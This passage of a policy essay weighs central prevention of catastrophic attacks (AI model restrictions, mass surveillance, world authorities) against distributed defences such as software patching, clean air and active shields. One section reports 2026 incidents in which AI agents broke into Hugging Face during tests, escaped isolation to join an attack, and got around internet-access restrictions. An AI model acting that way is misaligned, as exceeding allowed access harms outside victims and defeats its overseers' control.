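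Her argument works better for some dangers than for others. Hackers attack every day and would use a better tool immediately, so every month that defenders have it first is valuable. People who want to kill millions are much rarer. In the earlier example, a million capable people made about one attempt every ten years, so keeping the means from them for four months would prevent about 0.03 of an attempt. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would prevent 2.7 of the three expected over 30 years. Against attackers like these, nearly all the benefit comes from the defence, and a short delay helps only if governments would otherwise finish the defence too late.

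Biological defences also take longer than software patches. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. The American policy on DNA screening will take about as long to come fully into force. A four-month buffer is too short for such work, so it has to begin when people can foresee a capability, before any model has it. In 2025, Toner thought this point had already arrived for AI help with making known pathogens. She also says that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast, and that her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

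The evidence since then mostly supports her on hacking. Mosk's results suggest that defenders can use a few months well, and the open-weight models arrived about as soon as she expected. It is harder to say whether defenders needed those months. In the autumn of 2026 Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. Then came what people called "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. His comparison is also incomplete, because defenders had spent almost five months fixing flaws with Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. They could not have done that before an accidental release in April, so the restriction may partly explain why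 so little harm was visible in September.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on restricting access. They proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they defended this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a restriction relies on one chokepoint, so a single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave a society that had counted on it unprepared. Resilience protects people wherever the attack comes from. They also fear that governments would respond to each leak with a stricter rule, restricting first chips, then open-weight models, and then what researchers may publish.

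They point to automatic tools that for many years have found software flaws much faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, and they ended up mainly helping defenders, who could run them on their own code before releasing it. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software but later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In both cases a ban would have done defenders a lot of harm. Banning open-weight models may harm them too. According to The Next Web, the AI platform Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

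These precedents involve computers, where a failure rarely kills many people and defenders can learn from it. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, so they expect its effect on jobs to be gradual. They note that an attacker can skip this slow process. A hospital that wants better defences usually can't, so their own account of adoption gives a reason to expect defence to lag behind attack. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that governments have so far invested little in resilience. They blame the low investment on political paralysis, which they think also makes it tempting for a president to restrict a few AI companies by decree.

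For biology, however, Toner and the two Princeton authors recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is still centralised prevention, but it restricts far fewer people than a ban on open-weight models would, and it also works against attackers who don't use AI. If governments let AI models spread, though, more people will know what to order, so the companies that screen orders will have to make fewer mistakes.

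## What a central preventer costs and how it fails

An authority that watches everybody has to flag people, and nearly everyone it flags will be innocent because the people it is looking for are so rare. By comparison, a DNA company that wrongly flags an order only delays somebody's experiment.

### False alarms

Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else, which is far better than any known test of people's intentions. It would catch 7,920 dangerous people and miss 80. It would also flag about eight million harmless people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags would be dangerous.

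Testing the flagged people again works best when the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If they are, and the second test is equally accurate, it clears all but about 8,000 of the eight million people wrongly flagged, and about half of the remaining flags are right. But the same cause often produces errors in both tests. A chemistry teacher who buys odd materials and reads about explosives will look suspicious to any test that relies on such signs. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged are like the teacher, around 800,000 will fail every such test.

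| Who is screened | Dangerous people | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody, once | 8,000 | 7,920 | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everybody, with an independent second test | 8,000 | 7,841 | 8,000 | About half |
| The same, if a tenth of false alarms have a lasting cause | 8,000 | 7,841 | 807,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 people with dangerous skills, of whom 1 in 10,000 is dangerous | 10 | 9 or 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

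Targeting is attractive because a police force can look carefully into the 110 people flagged in the last row. But these flags are more reliable only because the group contains a hundred times the usual share of dangerous people. If biologists are no more dangerous than anyone else, screening them produces the same 100 false alarms and probably no attacker. That is still a much smaller burden than eight million false alarms, though an attacker outside the group escapes the screening.

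Screening the same people repeatedly flags more harmless people if every flag counts. A detector that runs once a day, with independent errors, would flag 31 per cent of harmless people, about 2.4 billion, at least once over a year.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what follows each one. If an officer can dismiss each in five minutes, eight million a day would occupy about 150,000 officers, which the world could easily afford. If each led to a raid, the system would be intolerable. But officers making quick checks would almost never see a real attack. In the earlier example, a million capable people made three attempts in 30 years, so this detector would raise about 29 billion false alarms per attempt. An officer who had dismissed every alarm for twenty years would probably dismiss a real one too. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images missed 7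 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

### What bulk telephone records achieved

The best-documented test of mass surveillance is a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which for years collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could start a search only with a number that an official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. From there the analyst could look up everyone that number had contacted, then their contacts, then theirs. If each person called 100 others and none of the lists overlapped, one suspect would lead to about a million people.

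Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. Congress and President Obama then asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, to examine it. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value". The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

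Officials had offered twelve success stories. In five, the records only helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In six others, including a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, they mainly repeated or confirmed what the FBI had learned or could have learned by other means. Investigators discovered the subway plot because the NSA was already reading the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and a man near Denver wrote to him for advice on explosives. The records helped identify an unknown suspect only in the twelfth case, that of Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. He had sent money to a Somali terrorist group but had not planned an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before.

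The government also argued that the records might have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA had listened to one of the future hijackers call an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, but didn't know he was in San Diego. The board replied that the government already knew the safe house's number, so it could have asked the phone companies who was calling it. And the CIA knew that the hijacker had a US visa, but didn't tell the FBI.

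The White House replied that the programme was lawful, citing its 36 appearances before a special surveillance court, but said it should change to win more public confidence, according to Transcend Media Service's *US Government Privacy Board Says NSA Bulk Collection of Phone Data Is Illegal*. Two of the board's five members opposed its call to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, compared the programme's benefits and costs over a longer period, arguing that a preventive programme might prove its worth only when the next large plot came, and that people would see only a tiny fraction of the records before then.

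Brand has a point, because if the records would help to stop one major attack every 50 years, there would be an 87 per cent chance of seeing no benefit in seven years. Bostrom could defend a standing surveillance system in the same way. But there were real plots during the seven years, and in each of them the records could have given investigators information that they could not easily get otherwise. The records hardly ever did, which is better evidence about their usefulness than seven years without plots would be.

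Later evidence supports this. Common Dreams (2015) noted that the government still hadn't ended bulk collection a year after the report, but Congress ended it later in 2015. From then on, the companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those linked to a suspect. The oversight board reported in 2020 that this replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA had already shut it down by then. Also in 2020, an appeals court ruled that the original programme had been illegal and said officials had given a misleading impression of its role in catching Moalin.

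Other surveillance has done better. In July 2014 the board reviewed a programme that read the communications of chosen foreigners, about 89,000 of them in 2013. It found around 30 cases in which the programme had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed British surveillance powers in 2016, found a proven case for collecting some communications in bulk, partly because spies overseas can't ask a foreign telephone company for records. So bulk collection can be useful when the same information can't be obtained by request. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues, covering 40 years of studies, found that surveillance cameras reduce crime by about 13 per cent, mostly in car parks, which is far less than Bostrom's argument requires.

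In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann cite the drug trade as evidence that current surveillance can't stop even a huge illegal business. They worry that people building a biological weapon could use the smugglers' hidden channels for money and goods. A weapons project would be harder to notice than the cocaine trade because it would be smaller and have fewer customers who might talk.

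All these programmes traced contacts to catch people who plan with others. A man who works alone and tells nobody leaves no suspicious telephone records. To catch him, an authority would have to watch him work, which is why Bostrom's hypothetical Panopticon puts a camera on everyone.

### One authority, one failure

Surveillance that is too weak to stop a rare attacker may still help keep a government in power. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local Chinese governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that fewer protests followed. A ruler can tolerate a system that misses many of his opponents, because he only has to frighten most of them.

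The Foresight Institute uses this worry to argue against a world authority. To stop every rogue individual, the authority would need to monitor everybody who came near a dangerous technology and eliminate threats quickly. It would therefore have more surveillance and weapons than any government has ever had. But it would be made up of people, some people are malicious, and the more power it offers, the harder they will compete for it. Even if good people win, others can blackmail them or threaten their families. And if the authority fails, no outside power is left to limit the damage or take over its work. Robin Hanson, whom the institute cites, warns that if such a power destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too.

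The competition for power is the least certain part of this. Powerful offices attract ambitious people, but not all of them are cruel, and good institutions reject some of those who are. The argument about a single failure doesn't depend on that competition. Suppose 200 countries of equal population each have an independent 2 per cent chance of being a brutal tyranny at any time. On average, four will be tyrannies, and 2 per cent of humanity will live under them. If a single world government also has a 2 per cent chance, the average share of humanity under tyranny is the same, but the chance that everyone lives under tyranny at once rises from practically zero to 2 per cent. With many countries, people can also flee a bad government, and its neighbours can resist it or show its subjects something better.

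Setting up a central preventer is also dangerous, because countries that expect a rival to take over the world may attack first, and several of them have nuclear weapons. A world authority formed by treaty would avoid this if everyone trusted it. But a superpower that imposed global surveillance in an emergency, which Bostrom accepts as a possible solution, might well provoke a war.

Automation removes another protection, which is that people sometimes refuse to obey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was false. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and knew a great deal about the opposition. But in October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let 70,000 demonstrators march, and the regime soon collapsed. The Foresight Institute fears that armed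 robots would have followed orders, because machines that resist corrupt commands take longer to build than machines that don't.

### A tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a tyranny could last a thousand years. East Germany, the Stasi's state, lasted forty, and many others ended sooner. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* estimates that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians. It argues that they needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the chapter appeared in a 2008 book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Ćirković.

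Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of such regimes. The founder dies, and his successors may no longer believe in the cause enough to kill for it. Stalin's successors emptied most of the labour camps, and within a few years of Mao's death China began to allow private business. A regime could try to raise more faithful heirs by isolating them from foreign ideas. But in an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that this is hard while free countries exist, because the regime has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals.

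A world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no foreigners to weaken its future leaders' commitment to the regime. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological danger. Better surveillance might help a regime solve this problem by revealing which possible successors have doubts. AI that carries out a dead founder's wishes might also help, although Caplan wrote before such AI seemed likely.

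Bryan Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly, though he admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. He also wrote that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for it (Econlib, 2008). *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the outcome as less pressing than some other risks because a regime would have to do several unlikely things. It would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then make its position permanent.

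A global preventer would make some of those steps easier. Anyone deciding whether to create one needs to know how much it would raise the risk of a lasting tyranny. Caplan's 5 per cent doesn't measure that increase, because it covers every route to tyranny. Many people would still want a preventer that raised the risk of tyranny from 0.5 to 2 per cent a century if it lowered the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, but few would want it if the risk of extinction was only 1 per cent to begin with.

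### Disorder against dictatorship

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) offers a simple model for weighing these two dangers together. It divides the harm people suffer into disorder, which comes from other private individuals, and dictatorship, which comes from the state and its agents. Murder by a robber is disorder, while murder by the secret police is dictatorship. A state with more power to control robbers also has more power to abuse people.

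"The New Comparative Economics" draws a curve with the losses from dictatorship along the bottom and the losses from disorder up the side. Each point shows the least disorder a society can achieve with a given amount of dictatorship. The curve slopes downwards and normally flattens, because the first police officer prevents more crime than the thousandth. The total loss is smallest at the point where one more unit of dictatorship removes exactly one unit of disorder. For the control of business, the paper places four strategies along the curve in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership.

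A version with invented numbers shows what technology does to the choice. Let *g* be the power of the state, *D* the danger from private people and *A* how easily officials can abuse power. The total loss is

*D*/*g* + *Ag*

which is smallest when *g* = √(*D*/*A*).

| Change | Best level of state power | Loss from disorder | Loss from state abuse | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*D* = 100, *A* = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
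| Private attacks become four times as harmful | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Surveillance makes the state twice as effective | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Surveillance makes state power twice as easy to abuse | 7 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Surveillance does both | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

As Bostrom argues, people should accept a stronger state if mass destruction becomes easier. But even if they choose the best level of state power, they end up worse off, with more abuse by the state and more disorder. Cheaper surveillance lets the state catch more criminals with the same powers, but it also lets officials do more harm with those powers. In this example, people should want the state to have fewer powers in both cases, though they gain when surveillance helps catch criminals and lose when it helps officials do harm.

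The smooth curve fits burglary much better than it fits attacks that could each destroy civilisation. Suppose 30 such attempts are coming and the state has the same independent chance of stopping each one. If that chance is 50 per cent, catastrophe is almost certain. At 90 per cent, there is still a 96 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but this falls to 26 per cent at 99 per cent and to 3 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from raising the chance of stopping each attempt above 90 per cent. A half-built surveillance state would then impose most of the abuse and provide almost no protection, so the sensible choices are a modest state with other defences or an extremely strong one. Djankov and colleagues allow for curves of other shapes and note that the best institutions never lie on a stretch like this. If only one attempt is likely, however, a 50 per cent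 chance of stopping it halves the risk, so moderate measures are worth a lot.

The curve also differs between countries. Djankov and colleagues call its position civic capital, and say that Sweden could get decent results with anything from laissez-faire to socialism, while Albania's property rights would remain insecure even with a perfect balance. A preventer with global reach would have to work in places with very little civic capital. Djankov and colleagues also warn that institutions which work well in one country can work badly when a conqueror imposes them on another. They add that politicians often choose institutions to keep themselves in power or get rich.

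### Custodians that cause the harm

A custodian can cause a disaster without meaning to harm anyone. The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, in 1978. She worked above a laboratory that kept the virus, and the official inquiry concluded that she caught it from there. In 2015 a US Army facility turned out to have sent live anthrax spores, which should have been killed, to laboratories in several states. Background checks on people who apply for sensitive jobs are a standard form of prevention, but hackers linked to China stole the records of 21.5 million people from the US government's collection.

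In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread to more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The attackers used a hacking tool that the NSA had developed and lost. The NSA had kept the software flaw behind the tool secret for years so that it could exploit the flaw itself, which left vulnerable computers exposed to anyone else who found it.

AI laboratories had comparable accidents in 2026. The AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations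 in misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused much of the work on its most capable models.

These two companies also keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public. Their restrictions may well have reduced misuse by customers, but they did nothing to prevent harm from inside the companies. The damage came from tests meant to measure danger. Nobody is known to have died. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before the custodian knew that its own agents were responsible. A central preventer that tests dangerous technologies in secret, where nobody outside can notice its mistakes, could take much longer to discover them.

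Accidents like this are a reason to have few custodians as well as to watch them. After Parker's death, countries destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over, until only two official stores remained. Fifty laboratories with the virus would probably have had more accidents than two.

### Whether checks are enough

Defenders of central prevention reply that a society can limit these dangers by dividing powers, auditing the authority and giving it a narrow task. The NSA programme shows that these safeguards can work. It had all three, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had used the records to persecute people. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) said it had found no wilful violation in seven years of oversight. Brand added that the government had reported its own mistakes to the court and corrected them before the leak.

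However, the narrow mandate did little to limit what the government collected. The law allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government persuaded the court that nearly everybody's call records were relevant, and the NSA collected them, although the law didn't mention the NSA. A majority of the oversight board concluded that the law didn't authorise the programme. The public couldn't object, because it didn't know how officials were interpreting the law.

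The judges heard only from the government's lawyers. They first approved the programme in 2006, but no judge wrote a full explanation of why it was legal until August 2013, after the leak. The Foresight Institute calls the court's procedure a rubber stamp because it approved almost every request. The approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems, since lawyers tend to withdraw or rewrite requests that a judge is likely to refuse. The more serious defect is that no lawyer argued against the government. Former judges of the court told the board that they would decide better on new programmes if they heard an opposing lawyer. Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that the board's members had agreed unanimously on ten of their twelve recommendations, including one to give the court such an opponent. Congress acted on that recommendation in 2015.

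The board responsible for auditing the programme was also unreliable. It had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the first story about the programme appeared. Until then, no outside body had published an assessment of whether the programme worked. An authority can also escape oversight if it can dismiss its auditors. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it unable to start new investigations.

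Dividing powers has its own drawback. Suppose three independent bodies control a preventer. Over some period, each has a 10 per cent chance of being taken over by people who want to abuse the preventer. When a real attack is coming, each has a 95 per cent chance of recognising it and approving action in time.

| Approval needed from | Chance that abusers control the system | Chance of stopping a real attack |
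|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 27% | 99.99% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 86% |

Two out of three looks like a good compromise. In the earlier example, an authority had to stop 97 per cent of attempts if 100,000 people could cause a catastrophe, and 99.7 per cent if a million could. Two out of three would be enough in the first case but not quite enough in the second. A society can give its preventer less time to ask for permission when the technology is more dangerous.

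The three bodies are also unlikely to be independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one party or one emergency will put all three under the same control, no voting rule can reduce the chance of abuse below 5 per cent. After the attacks of 2001, the American president authorised bulk collection on his own, and the court did not begin reviewing the telephone records until 2006.

Limits on what a system can detect are more dependable than limits on what officials may do with it. If a program only compares DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences, a later government could add sequences to the list, but it couldn't use the program to identify protesters or journalists' sources. It could use a database of everyone's telephone calls to find those sources on its first day in office, just by changing the rules. Cameras in every home carry the same risk, even if the agency that runs them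 now looks only for pathogens.

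## Distributed defence as an alternative

Distributed defence makes attacks fail or do little damage, using protections that many separate people and organisations own. For example, if the air in every school, office and train were clean enough to stop a disease from spreading, a man who released a pathogen might infect the people near him but could not start a pandemic. Nobody would have to identify him beforehand. Some of these protections, such as air filters, also avoid the problem of false alarms because they work without anyone having to decide who is a suspect.

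### Inventing the protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. People may eventually invent both, but the order matters. Nielsen gives the example of missiles, whose danger depends partly on whether somebody develops an effective shield before or after many countries deploy them.

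Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), he wrote the essay in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his approach d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In a review a year later, *d/acc* (2025), he says he wants technologies that help people defend themselves without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims belong together because free societies do best where defence is easy, whereas he expects easy attack to lead to war until the strongest side rules. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasts island powers, which could be open and democratic, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.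 The comparison is suggestive but not strong evidence, since military rulers governed Japan, also a group of islands, for centuries.

People who worry about AI made the objection Buterin found most compelling, that superhuman AI might arrive within about six years, before anyone could build the defences, so governments also had to slow the dangerous work. He replied that he would start with liability and, if that was not enough, would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. This would be centralised prevention, although it would leave ordinary laptops alone. Buterin calls both measures temporary because he expects laptops to match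 a supercomputer's abilities after about five years.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Whether defence can replace control depends on the offence–defence balance, roughly how hard attacking is compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several things, including cost, damage and the temptation to strike first. It argues that finding ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours.

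Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models deals with software. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker looks hard enough to find *A* and the defender *D*. If they search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

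The first term is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The example program has 400 flaws. The last column also assumes that customers install only three-quarters of the repairs, which is not part of the model.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws the attacker can use if customers install 75% of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 37 |
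| 100 | 75 | 81 |
| 200 | 100 | 125 |
| 300 | 75 | 131 |
| 400 | 0 | 100 |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of them, further improvement helps the defender, who eventually leaves nothing to exploit. If both sides use similar tools and therefore tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better throughout. But the last column never returns to zero, because some customers don't install the repairs.

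Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every route of attack and fully covering a route stops attacks along it. Missile defence probably fails this test. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles at a ship and the defender fires two interceptors at each, with a 70 per cent chance that any one interceptor hits. Nine missiles get through, and if both sides fire ten times as many, 90 get through. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, partly because they would get in one another's way.

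They leave pathogens to future work, but their condition suggests which biological defences are worth having. There are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine against each one, but the number of crowded rooms is finite, and a good filter removes airborne particles whatever their genetic sequence. Defences that don't require knowing the particular threat are therefore much more likely to catch up with attackers.

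### Repairing software with AI

Software companies have started to move along the curve in the table. In April 2026 Mozilla said that a single release of its Firefox browser had fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A few weeks earlier it had reported 22 found by an older Claude model. Mozilla argued that the flaws are finite and that defenders could hope to find them all. Finding them all would put Firefox at the right-hand end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but nobody knows how many flaws remain, and programmers add new ones as they write code.

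AI can also write repairs. In August 2025 DARPA, an American military research agency, held the final of a competition for fully automatic systems. The organisers planted 63 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real flaws, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

So far the benefit is clearer in repairs than in attacks, since Mosk found no fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that models in which investment eventually favours the defender assume that companies will invest. That assumption is least likely to hold for organisations that lag behind on security, which are the paper's main subject.

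Speed matters as well as the number of flaws. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the risk of a breach is very sensitive to how fast defenders detect an intruder compared with how fast he gets past each layer of defence. In a simple version, he has to pass ten layers, each taking an hour on average, and defenders also take an hour on average to notice him. If both times vary randomly, he has an even chance of passing each layer unnoticed and about one chance in 1,000 of passing all ten.

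If AI makes the attacker twice as fast but doesn't speed up the defenders, his chance of success rises to 1.7 per cent, and the defenders would need 17 layers to bring it back down. If he is ten times as fast, it rises to 39 per cent. Defenders can also slow him down by limiting how much data anyone can transfer at once, locking accounts, or requiring a person to approve risky actions, though these measures also delay honest users.

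Some software leaves an intruder much less to exploit. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, a small operating system core that lets each part of a program reach only the memory and devices it needs. Its developers have proved mathematically that it keeps the parts separate, so an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. However, the proof covers only this core, and replacing the software that hospitals and power stations now run on would take many years.

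### Stopping a pandemic without stopping the attacker

Distributed defence is harder in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still working on a cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

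These arguments apply mainly to treatments and vaccines, which people can develop only once they know the pathogen. Detection, clean air and protective equipment can be in place beforehand. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filters and ventilation already clean much of the indoor air, and pocket devices that detect the virus tell people when to put on a mask. About 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and the disease disappears within two months.

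Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, clean air halves this number, and masks and staying at home reduce it by a further 40 per cent. The table uses a standard epidemic model in which nobody is immune at first and people mix at random.

| Measures | People each case infects at first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% of people catch the disease |
| Masks and staying at home | 1.8 | 73% |
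| Clean air | 1.5 | 58% |
| All of these | 0.9 | The outbreak dies out |

Either measure alone leaves a very large epidemic, but both together end it because each case then infects fewer than one other person. If each case normally infected 12 others, however, as with measles, the same measures would reduce that number only to 3.6, and about 97 per cent of people would still catch the disease.

Early detection makes the other measures more useful. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner means finding it when 1/128 as many people have the disease. British scientists repeatedly found related polioviruses in London sewage in the first half of 2022, and the government offered children extra vaccinations before anyone in the country was paralysed. But those scientists knew what to look for. Detecting a new pathogen requires broader genetic sequencing, which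 costs more, and somebody has to recognise an unfamiliar sequence as dangerous. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed AIDS in 1981, so a slow disease could infect many people before they fell ill.

The evidence on clean air is encouraging but uneven. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells and colleagues compared classrooms near Philadelphia with and without ultraviolet lamps. About 13 per cent of susceptible children caught measles in the rooms with lamps and 54 per cent in the others. Later school trials found smaller effects, probably because the children also met on buses and at home. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) studied more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found at least 74 per cent fewer Covid infections in those with mechanical ventilation, but only about 300 classrooms had it and the study was not randomised. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran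 a randomised trial in Australian nursing homes and found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet lamps, a difference that could be due to chance. Clean air might halve transmission across a whole society, but no study has shown this.

Masks, too, have achieved less in practice than they could. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 respirator cuts the particles a person inhales by at least 90 per cent. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in some villages and not in others. Promotion raised the share of people wearing a mask properly from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic Covid fell by about 9 per cent. Most people still went without, and those who wore masks mostly had cloth or surgical ones. People would presumably take more care to wear masks against a disease that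 killed a third of those infected, if they had good respirators at home.

Defending everybody costs far more than attacking, but it may still be affordable. If a reusable respirator costs $30 and lasts ten years, equipping 330 million Americans costs about $1 billion a year, or $3 per person. An attacker might spend a ten-thousandth of that $1 billion, but the defence is still viable if it works and society can afford it. Missile defence shows that a society can't always afford a defence that works. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States spent heavily on its Strategic Defense Initiative in the Cold War without getting close to a reliable shield.

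### Active shields

Filters and software repairs work without identifying an attacker. Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson want to go further and propose "multipolar active shields". An active shield is a deployed system that detects and automatically responds to attacks. In the version published by the Foresight Institute, sensors record how people use dangerous technologies, and software analyses the data in encrypted form. Humans learn nothing unless the software finds a pattern that the participants have agreed in advance to treat as a threat. The authors compare this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. If the software finds a threat, machines intervene.

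Separate owners run the shield's components to prevent it from becoming a tyranny. The components monitor one another as well as the public, and if one attacks people illegitimately, the others combine to overpower it.

This arrangement protects people better against force than against spying. Suppose ten owners each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that six or more are corrupt, and can overpower the rest, is about three in a million. But if every owner can read the data, one corrupt owner can leak them, and the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges this problem. Other owners can see a machine attack somebody, but they may never notice one quietly copying a file. Encryption that no single owner can undo would help, although the paper says such methods are for now much more expensive and difficult to use than ordinary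 ones.

The design also needs extensive surveillance, because sensors would have to look inside small laboratories, and the authors accept that homes may no longer be private. The shield would collect nearly as much data as Bostrom's Panopticon, and the main difference would be who could read it. False alarms would be at least as harmful as the surveillance, because a machine that intervenes automatically could hurt many innocent people before anyone corrected the mistake.

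Somebody also has to decide what counts as a threat. The proposal is to publish the design and let the parties agree on the rules, much as thousands of computers enforce a single set of rules on Ethereum. But in 2016, after a thief took about $50 million from an Ethereum project, most participants changed the record to return the money. A minority refused, and the network split in two. A similar dispute between the owners of armed robots could start a war. Even if enforcement is distributed, the same rules have to apply to everyone, including laboratories that disagree with them.

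Getting to such a system may be the most dangerous part. A country able to deploy a shield that respects privacy could also deploy one that doesn't, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. The authors say they have no simple answer, and admit they fear that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. They describe ThinThread, an NSA prototype that would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and built a system without that protection.

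### Watching the watchers

Brin's answer to surveillance is sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch those in power. He thinks cameras will become so small and cheap that nobody can prevent surveillance from above, so the best protection is to let everybody see everything that happens in public. Sousveillance applies his idea of reciprocal accountability to the watchers. Duettmann (2024) notes in *Gaming the Future* that smartphone cameras already make human enforcement more accountable. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, the police first described a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted the officer of murder.

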